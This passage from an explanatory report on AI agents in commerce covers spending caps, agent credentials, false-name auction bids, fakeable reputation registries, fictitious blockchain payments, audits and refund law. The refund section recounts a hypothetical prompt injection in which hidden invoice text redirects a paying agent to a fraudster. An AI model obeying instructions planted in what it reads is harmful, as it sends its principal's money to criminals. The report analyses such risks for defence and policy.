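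Zheng and colleagues compared the rules on batches of 16 to 64 payments, with a quarter of the recipients open to change. ActWithin reduced the worst-case loss by about 16–17% on amounts from simulated bank data and by 10–13% on amounts from test scenarios. The reduction was only 2.7% when they kept the payment sequences from those scenarios intact, and 1.3% on the simulated bank data when they allowed one change in a batch of 64. They invented the recipients and the changes, so these figures compare the rules but don't estimate how much businesses would save.

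ActWithin and the rule it was compared with both allowed all 37 legitimate plans, and ActWithin lowered the worst-case loss by 13.7%. A faulty agent could still use up the allowance on a wrong payment, which would block a correct change. Another test ran one batch of eight payments on a local test version of the software that the MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet uses for delegated payments.

Waiting for confirmation is better where deadlines allow it, because the model predicts no wrong payments if the payment system can verify the current plan before every payment is due. In the batch of eight, where the payer allowed two changes, ActWithin had no advantage over an amount cap when four or fewer payments were due before verification. ActWithin is therefore most useful when many payments of different sizes can't wait. Zheng and colleagues have not tested it with AP2, which lets a user limit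 how many times an agent reuses a mandate but has no standard way to group alternative recipients.

### How much protection a cap provides

With an enforced cap, a principal can be sure of the most an agent can spend. But a cap that is too tight can send a resource to a less valuable use, as when the hospital's $150 limit let a marketing firm win an hour of the toxicologist's time.

A principal can set an agent's budget by weighing the possible losses against the value of the purchases it allows. Suppose that on one day in 200, an agent malfunctions and wastes its entire daily budget. Raising the budget from $100 to $200 would increase the average loss by 50 cents a day. This is worthwhile if the additional purchases are worth, on average, over 50 cents a day more to the principal than they cost. The principal could also keep the $100 cap and approve larger purchases individually, if someone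 is available to answer in time.

An owner with 50 agents, each with a $100 spending cap, can spend $5,000 in total. A cap meant to stop one buyer from dominating a market therefore has to cover the combined spending of all the owner's agents.

Small purchases can also do harm out of proportion to their price. A forecast that costs a tenth of a cent could lead the cooperative to skip irrigation and lose a crop worth $10,000. An agent can hurt people outside the transaction for very little money. At RentAHuman's median bounty of $25, $100 could hire four people.

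Lowering the cap would do little to reduce such harm and would block many harmless purchases. Limits on whom the agent can pay and what it can buy are more useful. The cooperative could let its agent buy forecasts freely up to the daily budget but require a person to approve any hiring, even for $1. It could also have the agent buy a second forecast, for another tenth of a cent, and compare it with the first before making an expensive irrigation decision.

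## Identity verification and reputation

A cap on one owner's purchases works only if the platform knows which agents that owner controls. If an agent tries to book an hour with a toxicologist on behalf of a hospital, the platform may want to verify that the principal really is the hospital, that the software is the hospital's agent, and that the hospital authorised the booking.

Verifying one of these does not verify the others. An employee might use an agent the hospital never approved, or a criminal might take over an approved agent and make bookings for someone else. A signed mandate shows that the holder of a key authorised a purchase, but the platform still has to find out whose key it is.

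### How a signed credential works

A credential lets an issuer the seller trusts vouch for an agent the seller has never dealt with. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay provide credentials for shopping agents. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* how Cloudflare checks these credentials for merchants.

To get a credential, the agent's developer creates a private key, which the agent uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The developer registers the agent with Visa or Mastercard, and the card network publishes the public key in its directory.

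When the agent visits a shop's website, it signs its request. The request also contains an identifier for the key, the times when the signature takes effect and expires, a single-use code, and a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. Cloudflare looks up the public key, confirms that the signature is current, and rejects the request if it has recently seen the same code, because someone may have copied an earlier request. It then checks the label and uses the public key to verify the signature.

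A request that passes verification came from someone who holds a registered agent's private key. Someone who stole the key would pass too, so the issuer needs a way to revoke credentials. A card network can delete the public key from its directory, but Cloudflare keeps copies of keys it has fetched, so a stolen key might keep working until Cloudflare refreshes its copy.

W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2023), a draft web standard, describes another method of revocation, for credentials that the holder presents directly. The issuer publishes a list with one bit for each credential and revokes a credential by changing its bit. A list for 100,000 credentials is at most about 12,500 bytes. The seller downloads the whole list, so the issuer can't tell which of the 100,000 holders the seller is dealing with. But a seller that updates its copy once a day could accept a stolen credential for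 up to a day after the issuer revokes it.

### False names in auctions

A credential that identifies an agent's software but not its owner does not stop the owner from registering several agents that appear to belong to different parties. The owner can use these Sybil identities to win an auction it would otherwise lose.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction to several items. It chooses the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids, and each winner pays the loss it causes the other bidders. If every bidder has only one identity, each does best to bid its true values.

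Suppose two machines are for rent for the same hour. Bidder L values the pair at 10 and bidder S values it at 9, and neither has any use for one machine alone. If both bid honestly, L wins and pays 9, the value S would have received without L.

Now S poses as two bidders, each offering 9 for a different machine. Together they offer 18, which beats L's 10. Without the first false bidder, L would win and the other bidders would get 10 in value. With it, they get 9, the second false bidder's offer. The first false bidder therefore pays 10 − 9 = 1, and so does the second. S gets both machines for 2. Total value falls from 10 to 9, and the seller's income falls from 9 to 2.

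S takes a risk if it doesn't know how much L will bid. If L bids *V*, somewhere between 9 and 18, each false bidder pays *V* − 9, so S's profit is

9 − 2(*V* − 9) = 27 − 2*V*

S gains if L bids less than 13.5 and loses if L bids between 13.5 and 18. If L bids 14, for example, S pays 10 for machines worth 9 to it. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) also describes attacks that backfire and cites a result that VCG auctions can still perform reasonably well under some assumptions about bidders' values.

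Changing the auction rules can't completely solve the problem of bidders using false names. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) proved that no auction for several items can always choose the most valuable allocation while making it best for everyone to bid honestly under one name.

Suppose two bidders each want a different machine and value it at 8, while a third values the pair at 12. The first two should win, since 8 + 8 is more than 12. Either could still win by bidding just above 4 while the other bids 8. Honest bidding is best only if a winner can't lower its price by changing its bid, so the auction can charge each of them no more than about 4.

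Next, suppose a single bidder values each machine at 8. It could pose as the two separate bidders and pay about 8 in total, so the auction can't charge it more than that when it uses one name. But then a bidder that values each machine at 5 could claim to value them at 8 each. It would get machines worth 10 to it for about 8, even though the bidder that values the pair at 12 should have won.

Bidding under false names can pay in a VCG auction when the items are worth more together than separately. Yokoo and colleagues show that it doesn't pay if the items are identical and each extra item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, point out that this exception is of limited use, because people often choose such auctions when the items are worth more together.

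A seller could instead sell both machines as one lot in a second-price auction, where a bidder's extra bids can only raise the price it pays. This would stop S, but the bidder that values the pair at 12 would win both machines, even though two separate users could have got a total value of 16.

Identity checks avoid that loss, and the platform doesn't have to check everyone. Conitzer and Yokoo prove that the platform need only check at least two identities in every group that a single bidder could have used to profit. In the example, the platform would ask both false bidders for identification. S could respond as only one of them, so the platform would remove the other and L would win. Most losing bidders could remain anonymous. S could still pay a friend to act as the second bidder.

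### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004, the draft standard for registering agents on a blockchain, lets anyone register without approval. It has separate registries for agents' identities, customers' feedback and independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined the identity and feedback registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. The registry for independent checks was not yet in use.

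| Finding | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

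Most of the 173,473 registrations were therefore placeholders. The share with working services may be even lower, because the analysis checked only that the file listed the services, although the study's abstract describes them as live. Ownership was also concentrated, with 1% of wallets on Ethereum holding 58.5% of the agents there. Some large accounts belonged to platforms that registered agents for their users, which is not deceptive.

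The feedback registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet. The study flagged reviewers whose wallets received their first funds from the same source. This is indirect evidence of shared control, because one company can fund wallets for unrelated people. But the largest groups also rated many agents in turn with the same scores and labels, which suggests automation. BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, and the 45 flagged ones wrote nearly all the feedback.

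Scores are easy to manipulate because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and almost any number counts as a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating of

(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

moves the average to *τ*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the typical agent needed only one perfect score to reach an average of 90. On Base, a fake rating cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70.

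Genuine feedback would be hard to interpret too. Some reviewers used the rating field to record revenue in dollars, and others used the same label for scores out of 5 and out of 100. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of feedback had no proof of payment or link to a task.

The study makes six recommendations:

- Define a standard test of whether an agent is active, and hide those that fail it.
- Give each type of rating a fixed unit and range.
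- Replace the plain average with a median or similar measure, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Link each rating to a payment or a completed task.
- Make influence more expensive as more money depends on the score, for example by requiring a deposit that reviewers lose if someone successfully disputes their rating.
- Group reviewers by source of funds or verified identity, and limit each group's influence.

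The study did not test these changes, and some would do little on their own. Using the median rating would limit the effect of one extreme review, but an attacker could outnumber 100 honest reviews with 101 false ones for about 27 cents on Base. Requiring proof of payment would not stop an attacker from paying its own agent and getting the money back. Grouping reviewers by source of funds would help more, until attackers learned to fund each wallet separately.

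The number of registered agents is also a poor guide to the number of people behind them. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts 386,665 ERC-8004 identities on 26 blockchains in August. Comparing this count with the May figures does not give a reliable growth rate, because the August totals for Ethereum and Base are lower, so the two studies must have counted differently.

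### Ratings that are harder to fake

A bad reputation deters cheating only if the cheat can't start again under a new name. *Agent Bazaar* simulated a used-car market with 12 sellers, some of them run by one dishonest agent that described poor cars as good ones. Whenever one identity's approval rating fell below 30%, the agent replaced it with a new identity that started at 80%.

When the dishonest agent controlled three of the 12 seller identities, it took less than 5% of sales revenue. With nine, it took between 10% and 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. Buyers also became more cautious, making about six bids per round instead of ten. When the agent had six identities, telling buyers that ran on Gemini to check each description against the car's price and the seller's reputation cut the agent's share of revenue by about 30%. A platform could also start new sellers with a low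 rating so that a cheat gains nothing by replacing an identity. However, honest newcomers would then struggle to find their first customers.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) proposes a seller rating based on payments by customers who have other sellers in common with the buyer. Suppose the farm cooperative has paid a weather service $4 and is considering a seller of soil data. Another customer has paid each of these sellers $8. In one version of the method, this customer adds $4 to the soil-data seller's score, because $4 is the smallest of the three payments. A second customer that has paid each seller $1 adds $1, for a total score of $5.

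To fake a score of $5, the soil-data seller could invent customers and have them pay it any amount, because it would get that money back. But these customers would also have to pay the weather service at least $5 in total, which the seller could not recover. Inventing a thousand customers instead of ten would not reduce the cost. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake score can never exceed what the attacker spends at sellers it doesn't control.

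The method was tested on real x402 payments, using 813 buyers that later bought from a new seller. The table compares how often each rule ranked that seller first with the estimated cost of faking a high rank for all 813 buyers.

| Ranking rule | Ranked the buyer's next seller first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
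| Number of customers shared with the buyer's existing sellers | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Best version of Anduin | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Anduin was about as accurate as counting shared customers, but manipulating it to gain first place cost 23 times as much. An attacker could still gain first place with the largest buyer for $291, about 2% of what that buyer had spent in 90 days. The test measured which sellers buyers chose, but a popular seller can still provide bad data.

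The guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't own any of the buyer's existing sellers. A patient attacker could become an existing seller by first offering a cheap, honest service. New buyers get no ratings, and a new seller has none until it shares a customer with one of the buyer's sellers. A related risk is that clients will make larger payments to a seller with a fake reputation. *AgentValve* (2026) addresses this by limiting how much they can lose.

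### How large a deposit has to be

A platform can also require each agent to put up a deposit, which it loses if the platform catches it cheating. Suppose that an owner has *k* identities with a deposit of *D* each, that cheating gains it *G*, and that the platform catches it with probability *q* and takes all the deposits. If the owner keeps its gain either way, cheating doesn't pay when

*qkD* > *G*

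In the VCG example, S gained 7 by using two false names. To deter this, each deposit would have to exceed 3.50 if the platform always caught S, or 7 if it caught S half the time.

The deposit also has to cover everything its owner could gain by cheating before the platform reacts. A seller with a $100 deposit could take $5 from each of 200 buyers, deliver nothing and come out $900 ahead even after losing the deposit. To prevent this, the platform could stop the seller from accepting new orders once its undelivered orders total $100. The platform would also have to hold the deposit until buyers have had time to complain.

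Deposits work best when cheating is easy to detect. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a bidder that wins under two names and abandons one of them. Suppose bidder L offers $100 for a pair of machines and another bidder offers $40 for the first machine alone. A third bidder, which values the second machine at only $20, bids $100 for the first machine under one name and $60 for the second under another. Both names win, and the VCG rule charges $40 for the first machine and nothing for the second. The third bidder abandons the first name without paying the $40 and keeps the second machine for free. L gets neither machine, although the pair was worth $100 to it.

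A deposit of more than $20 per identity, which a winner loses if it fails to pay, would make this trick unprofitable. Deposits work less well for a toxicologist's advice, because the platform may not be able to tell whether the advice was bad. It could also take an honest expert's deposit by mistake.

Another approach is to make each extra identity less useful. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a vote between two options in which each additional vote raises an option's chance of winning by one percentage point. If winning is worth $1 to a voter, an extra identity is worth 1 cent, so the voter would not pay 2 cents to create one. However, the less popular option sometimes wins.

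A deposit costs even honest users the interest they could have earned on the money. At 5% interest, a $1,000 deposit costs $50 a year, as much as a seller would earn from 50,000 forecasts at a tenth of a cent each. A large company would barely notice the expense.

### Who decides which agents can trade

Platforms can combine several kinds of identity check. "Know your agent" checks, named after the "know your customer" rules that banks follow, establish who is responsible for an agent. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each human only one credential, for example after an iris scan.

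| Check | What it shows | What a second identity requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open registry | Someone controls the agent's key | A small network fee | Very weak protection against Sybil identities |
| Card-network credential | The network has approved the agent | Another approval | The network can refuse or remove an agent |
| "Know your agent" check | Who is responsible for the agent | Another person or company to register it | The owner has to disclose private information |
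| Deposit | The owner has money at risk | Another deposit | It favours owners with more money |
| Proof of personhood | A distinct person is behind the agent | Another person's credential | It excludes people who can't or won't enrol |

The card networks' approval process is much stricter than ERC-8004's open registration. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how merchants can recognise "Visa-approved" agents. For full access, developers must register the agent and complete Visa's onboarding, certification, compliance and security processes. These requirements make it difficult to create many false identities, but they could also keep out a student who has built a legitimate agent.

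Being denied a credential matters more if shops turn away every agent without one. Mastercard says its framework lets retailers accept agents it has approved while blocking untrusted traffic. Cloudflare plans to let website owners admit all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard through a single rule. These tools would save shops work, but they would also let a few companies decide which agents can buy from much of the web. A credential issuer could charge high fees or reject a competitor's agent. Published criteria, a right of appeal and a choice of issuers would limit this power. Visa and Mastercard use the same underlying signature method, which should make it easier for shops to accept credentials from both.

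Proof of personhood would reduce the power of card networks, but it doesn't show whether an agent provides a good service. Ramji and colleagues add that identity standards for humans don't work well for software. One person may have good reasons to run 50 agents, so a platform would need to link all 50 to that person to cap their total spending. People can also sell or lend their credentials, and an agent may be able to hire them to do so, since RentAHuman has had bounties for creating accounts and getting past login checks.

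Any compulsory identification reduces privacy. Conitzer and Yokoo argue that demanding full identification would doom most online services, because users fear identity theft or want to stay anonymous. Agents could worsen this loss of privacy because they make so many small purchases. If a journalist's agent had to identify its owner every time it bought a company record, sellers could work out what she was investigating.

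A credential can work without revealing its holder's name to sellers. An issuer could verify a journalist's identity but tell sellers only which agents have the same owner, and disclose her name only if a court ordered it to. Sellers could still link her purchases to one another, and the issuer's records would be a tempting target for hackers and governments.

Many purchases don't justify the intrusion of checking who owns an agent. A seller that has already received a tenth of a cent for a forecast has little reason to ask who is buying it. The case for checking owners is stronger for auctions of several items, political advertising, hiring people and purchases that count towards a market limit. A platform could let agents spend a small amount anonymously and require identification above that. The allowance would have to be low enough that an owner could not do much harm by claiming it under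 a hundred false names.

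## Auditing and liability

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't settle who should pay when a purchase goes wrong. That also depends on what happened during the purchase, which outsiders can reconstruct only from a good audit trail. Suppose the farm cooperative's agent pays $180 for a pump sensor that never arrives. An investigator would need answers to four questions:

| Question | Records needed | What may remain unclear |
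|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the purchase? | The signed mandate and the limits in force at the time | Whether the manager understood the mandate |
| What did the agent know? | Its instructions and a copy of every listing, message and file it read | Whether the seller's claims were true |
| Why did it choose this seller? | The offers it compared, its written reasoning and the exact version of the model | Whether the written reasoning gives the real cause |
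| Who received the money? | The account, its legal owner and any later transfers | Whether the legal owner is a front for someone else |

The agent's software has to save a copy of what the agent read, because the seller can change the page later. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues recommend standard logs that include the agent's prompts, tool calls, outputs and the state of its environment. Investigators could then trace a bad outcome back through several agents to the decision that caused it.

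The reason for an agent's choice is the hardest part to establish, because a language model's explanation may not match what drove its decision. An investigator who has the saved offers can rerun the choice several times with the offers reordered. If the agent usually picks a different seller, the order probably influenced the purchase. The test needs the same version of the model because an update can change how an agent chooses, as it did when Gemini 2.5 Flash began to favour the top row of a page.

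The log also has to be hard to alter. Tomašev and colleagues suggest storing a hash of each entry in the next one. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and any change to the data changes the code. If the cooperative edited the entry for the sensor, that entry would no longer match the hash stored in the next entry. The cooperative could still recalculate every later hash, so an outsider needs to hold a recent one for comparison. Even then, the chain can't show that the entries were true or complete to begin with.

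### Who checks the records

The cooperative's logs contain the most detail about its agent's choice, but the cooperative decides what to keep and show. The marketplace operator sees many buyers and sellers, so it can notice a shop that often fails to deliver, or two bidders that take turns winning. The operator usually can't see an agent's reasoning, and may earn more by ignoring a problem.

An independent auditor can examine both the operator and the traders if they grant access. A public authority may have the legal power to demand records from several companies and punish them, so it is better placed to investigate a buyer that spreads its purchases over many markets. However, it might not act until after the harm is done.

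AI developers can also be a weak point because they often control both how their agents are tested and what the public learns about the results. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) gives this as a reason for independent audits that protect privacy and include certification and deliberate attempts to make agents misbehave. The paper doesn't work out how such an audit would operate in practice.

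### An audit of x402 payments

A public blockchain lets outsiders investigate without permission. In July 2026, Ling and colleagues published an audit of x402 payments on the blockchain Base, covering the 280 days to 23 June. They found 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million, averaging about 32 cents each.

They traced who had funded the wallets and grouped those with the same distinctive funder, or with improbably similar addresses, into clusters. Their main test was whether each payment left the payer's cluster. They also checked whether the recipient sent the money back.

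Suppose an owner gives 100 agents $1 each, all of them buy from the owner's own data service, and the service returns the $100 to the owner. The blockchain records 100 sales, but no outsider has earned anything. Ling and colleagues sorted the real payments into three classes:

| Class | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or no money left the cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
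| Internal: payer and recipient were in the same cluster, but some money left it | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: no link found between payer and recipient | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal cluster, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient. That recipient received $415,765 and sent 98.3% of it back to the wallets' original funder. Ling and colleagues did not call these payments fictitious because the rest of the money went elsewhere.

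The independent part of the trade was probably worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million, but its value could not be determined more precisely. The upper figure excludes only the fictitious payments. It includes internal payments because some may reflect real sales. For example, a company that manages wallets for many customers might record their purchases as transfers between wallets that it funded.

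The lower figure counts only unattributed payments to services listed in the x402 Bazaar, so it leaves out honest services that aren't listed there. It could also include fake sales, because an owner who funds the buyer and the seller from separate sources could escape the test.

### Why bot-like behaviour no longer reveals fraud

Older methods of detecting fake trades rely on signs of automation, such as constant activity, identical amounts and many accounts with one funder. Honest AI agents can show all of these signs. They may pay the same tenth of a cent for every request, and a wallet company may fund thousands of agents from one account. An agent that buys a forecast every hour will also pay at regular intervals.

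Payers in the fictitious class were active almost evenly around the clock, while customers of advertised services tended to have a daily rhythm. Given one payer of each kind, a measure of how evenly their activity is spread over the day would tell them apart correctly about 85% of the time. An auditor could use it to decide whom to investigate first, but it is too unreliable to prove fraud in a particular case.

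Ling and colleagues also trained models to recognise suspicious behaviour, and these flagged 88% of the payers in the unattributed class. This is weaker evidence than the money trail because people labelled the training examples and may have mistaken ordinary automation for fraud.

Fake payments were cheap to make because the facilitators covered the blockchain's fees. The fees for all 136.7 million payments came to roughly $356,000, or about a quarter of a cent each. Some public rankings order services by number of payments, so a service could climb them at almost no cost. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, the number of payments fell sharply. Some of the large campaigns were ending at about the same time, so the charge may explain only part of the fall.

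### A smaller count

Jin and colleagues counted far fewer x402 payments on Base, 11.64 million worth $639,049. The number is lower mainly because they covered only 30 days, with data collected on 3 August. At the same daily rate, 280 days would produce about 109 million payments. Jin and colleagues also used a shorter list of facilitators, 21 compared with 30.

The average payment was also much smaller, at 5.5 cents. This is probably in part because the 30-day count did not include the November campaign of self-payments, which added a lot of value to the longer count.

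Jin and colleagues checked that each payment took place but did not check whether the same party controlled both wallets. They counted 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, which they describe as a broad base of sellers. However, one owner can open thousands of wallets, and the Base services in the Bazaar had only 811 distinct payment addresses in June. Daily totals are just as easy to misread. Ling and colleagues found that a single pair of wallets raised the daily count by about 395,000 in June, slightly more than the average daily total in the later study.

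The ledger shows that money moved between wallets, but not who controls them, why the buyer paid or what they received. Auditors have to get that information from identity checks, delivery records and the agent's own logs, most of which are private.

### Independent audits and market-wide monitoring

An auditor can check a company's purchase records without reading all of its private logs. The company could give the auditor a hash of every record, which reveals nothing useful about the purchase. The auditor would then choose some records at random, and the company would disclose only those. A record altered after hashing would no longer match its hash. To detect missing records, the auditor could compare the number and total value of recorded purchases with figures from the payment provider.

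If 1% of an agent's purchases break the rules, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This holds whether the agent made ten thousand purchases or ten million. But if only one purchase in 100,000 breaks the rules, the chance falls to 0.3%. To find rare abuses, auditors would have to check the purchases where abuse is more likely, such as large payments and first payments to a new seller.

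Auditing even a sample of the data can cost more than buying all of it. If a person needs five minutes and $5 to check each record, checking 300 records costs $1,500, while a million forecasts at a tenth of a cent each cost $1,000. Full audits therefore make more sense for purchases that can do serious harm, such as hiring people or buying political advertising, than for routine data.

A company may also object that even a few records would reveal its plans, its customers' details or how its agent works. The auditor could remove names and sign a confidentiality agreement, but would still need to see enough to understand the agent's choice. An auditor that the company pays may be reluctant to report problems. Tomašev and colleagues discuss having the government license competing private auditors. Companies might then choose the most lenient one, unless the government checked the auditors'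 work.

Audits of individual companies can miss problems that involve several companies. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose continuously monitoring whole markets for circular payments and for prices that move together even when sellers exchange no messages. Incident reports would go into a shared database open only to approved overseers and monitoring systems.

Such monitoring would produce many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged one honest payment in a thousand, it could raise nearly 500 a day in a market with as many payments as x402 on Base. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems might help to monitor stronger ones, but say researchers need to understand the safety implications better. The monitor would also hold a detailed record of what everybody buys, which would be very valuable to hackers.

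### When an agent binds its principal

When an agent buys the wrong thing, contract and agency law determine whether its principal owes the seller, and payment rules determine whether a bank has to refund the principal. A good audit trail helps answer both questions.

Under agency law, a person who agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control can be bound by what the other does. Suppose a cooperative lets an employee spend up to $200 on a sensor, and the employee spends $250. The cooperative may still owe the shop $250 if it gave the shop good reason to think the employee could spend that much. It can then try to recover the extra $50 from the employee. If an AI agent overspends, the cooperative can't recover anything from it because it has no legal personality, so the cooperative bears the loss unless a contract or another law makes someone else pay.

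Companies may find it hard to avoid liability for their software's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. That case concerned a seller's software, but a seller could similarly argue that a buyer is responsible when its agent accepts a bad price.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents, because software doesn't respond to rewards and penalties as an employee does. They instead use the law to identify problems for engineers to solve. The interfaces that connect agents to shops can limit what an agent may do, and developers can train agents to put the user's interests first, as a human agent's duty of loyalty requires. Clear explanations could help users stop or reverse a purchase.

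These measures could prevent some losses, but they don't determine who pays for the rest. Desai and Riedl cite a journalist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. If the shop charged its advertised price and delivered the eggs, it didn't commit fraud, so the journalist would probably have to rely on the shop's goodwill or returns policy.

### Refunds under UK and US rules

Fraud is harder to classify when the fraudster deceives the agent instead of its owner. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, gives a hypothetical example. A small business lets its agent pay routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

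UK rules offer two possible ways to get the money back. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must refund a payment that the payer did not authorise. Authorisation requires consent, which the payer can give in advance without approving each payment. The bank could therefore argue that the agent's owner consented by letting it pay invoices. The owner could reply that this consent didn't cover a payment made on a fraudster's hidden instructions.

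The other route covers people whom fraudsters trick into sending money themselves. Since October 2024, UK rules have required payment companies to reimburse many such victims, including very small businesses. But the definition refers to attempts to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software. RUSI concludes that the payment may not qualify under either route, because the first could treat it as authorised and the second could require that a person was deceived.

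The owner's position may depend on what the agent had permission to do. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details from wider authority to choose whom to pay. A signed mandate could show which the owner granted, and a saved copy of the invoice would show the hidden text. Without both records, the owner might struggle to prove that the agent had been deceived.

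The United States has similar gaps. Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, generally does not treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account. This exception ends once the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. For credit cards, federal law limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with actual or apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. Both rules are written for payments made by a person, so it is unclear how they apply when an AI agent makes the payment.

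A buyer who pays with a digital token such as USDC has less protection. No bank or card network can reverse a completed blockchain transfer, so unless the money is still in escrow, the buyer usually depends on the seller for a refund.

### The banks' response

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned that AI shopping was developing faster than industry standards and consumer protection. According to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), they said customers did not know whether they would be protected or whom to contact if something went wrong. They also warned that agents might enter card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection.

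They proposed that companies disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, explain more about how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data. They also want different systems to work together and customers to be free to choose among them. Disclosure and better explanations would improve the audit trail, but none of the reported proposals settles who bears a loss. This matters to the banks because they may have to pay refunds.

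*Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that the US banks JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley are blocking agents from customers' accounts. Beliūnas argues that under Regulation E, sharing a password with an agent can shift liability to the customer. JPMorgan also blocks purchases by agents that have received card details from its customers, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

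Blocking agents prevents some losses but also stops customers from delegating legitimate purchases. Banks may not catch every agent, because one that logs in with a customer's password can look like the customer. In November, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported that major US banks were warning customers they might have to pay for agents' errors.

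### What regulators are doing

US regulators are examining whether banks unfairly make customers responsible for losses from AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). California is looking at the terms that banks impose (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026). This scrutiny has not yet led to a rule, and a bank's terms don't necessarily override consumer law. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the use of agents to test the limits of that law, perhaps in court.

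The question is also open in the UK. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) raises the questions of how payment law that requires predictable results can apply to AI systems that don't always behave the same way, and whether a central body should set requirements for agents' identities. It was published on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, whose posts are not official policy.

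The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes liability as unresolved. The report is based on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers. Most of the retailers were preparing for AI agents, but far fewer felt they had the guidance they needed. The association expects that the UK Financial Conduct Authority's Mills Review will have to address the problem.

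The EU faces a similar legal question because its 2015 payment services directive, on which the UK's 2017 regulations are based, also makes authorisation depend on the payer's consent. It is unclear whether EU authorities would treat permission to use an agent as consent to a payment that a fraudster tricked the agent into making.

### Where the loss should fall

One reason to make a particular party bear a loss is that it can prevent the loss most cheaply. Suppose fraudsters divert the payment on one in every 1,000 invoices, and the average invoice is for £900, so the expected loss is 90p per invoice. The business owner could phone every supplier to confirm its bank details, at a cost of £5 in time. The bank could compare each invoice's details with the supplier's usual account for 5p.

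The bank will spend the 5p on a phone check if it bears the loss, but it has little financial reason to do so if the owner bears it. However, if banks refund every mistake, owners have less reason to restrict their agents. As a compromise, the bank could refund payments to fraudsters when the owner had limited the agent to verified suppliers, and the owner could bear more of the loss when the agent was free to pay anyone. Developers might also pay a share, since one improvement to a model can protect every business that uses it.

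Insurance could spread the losses that remain. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that insurers charge more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls. Insurers would need reliable records of past losses to set prices. They would also have to prepare for many claims at once, because a hidden instruction that deceives one agent may deceive thousands of others that run on the same model.
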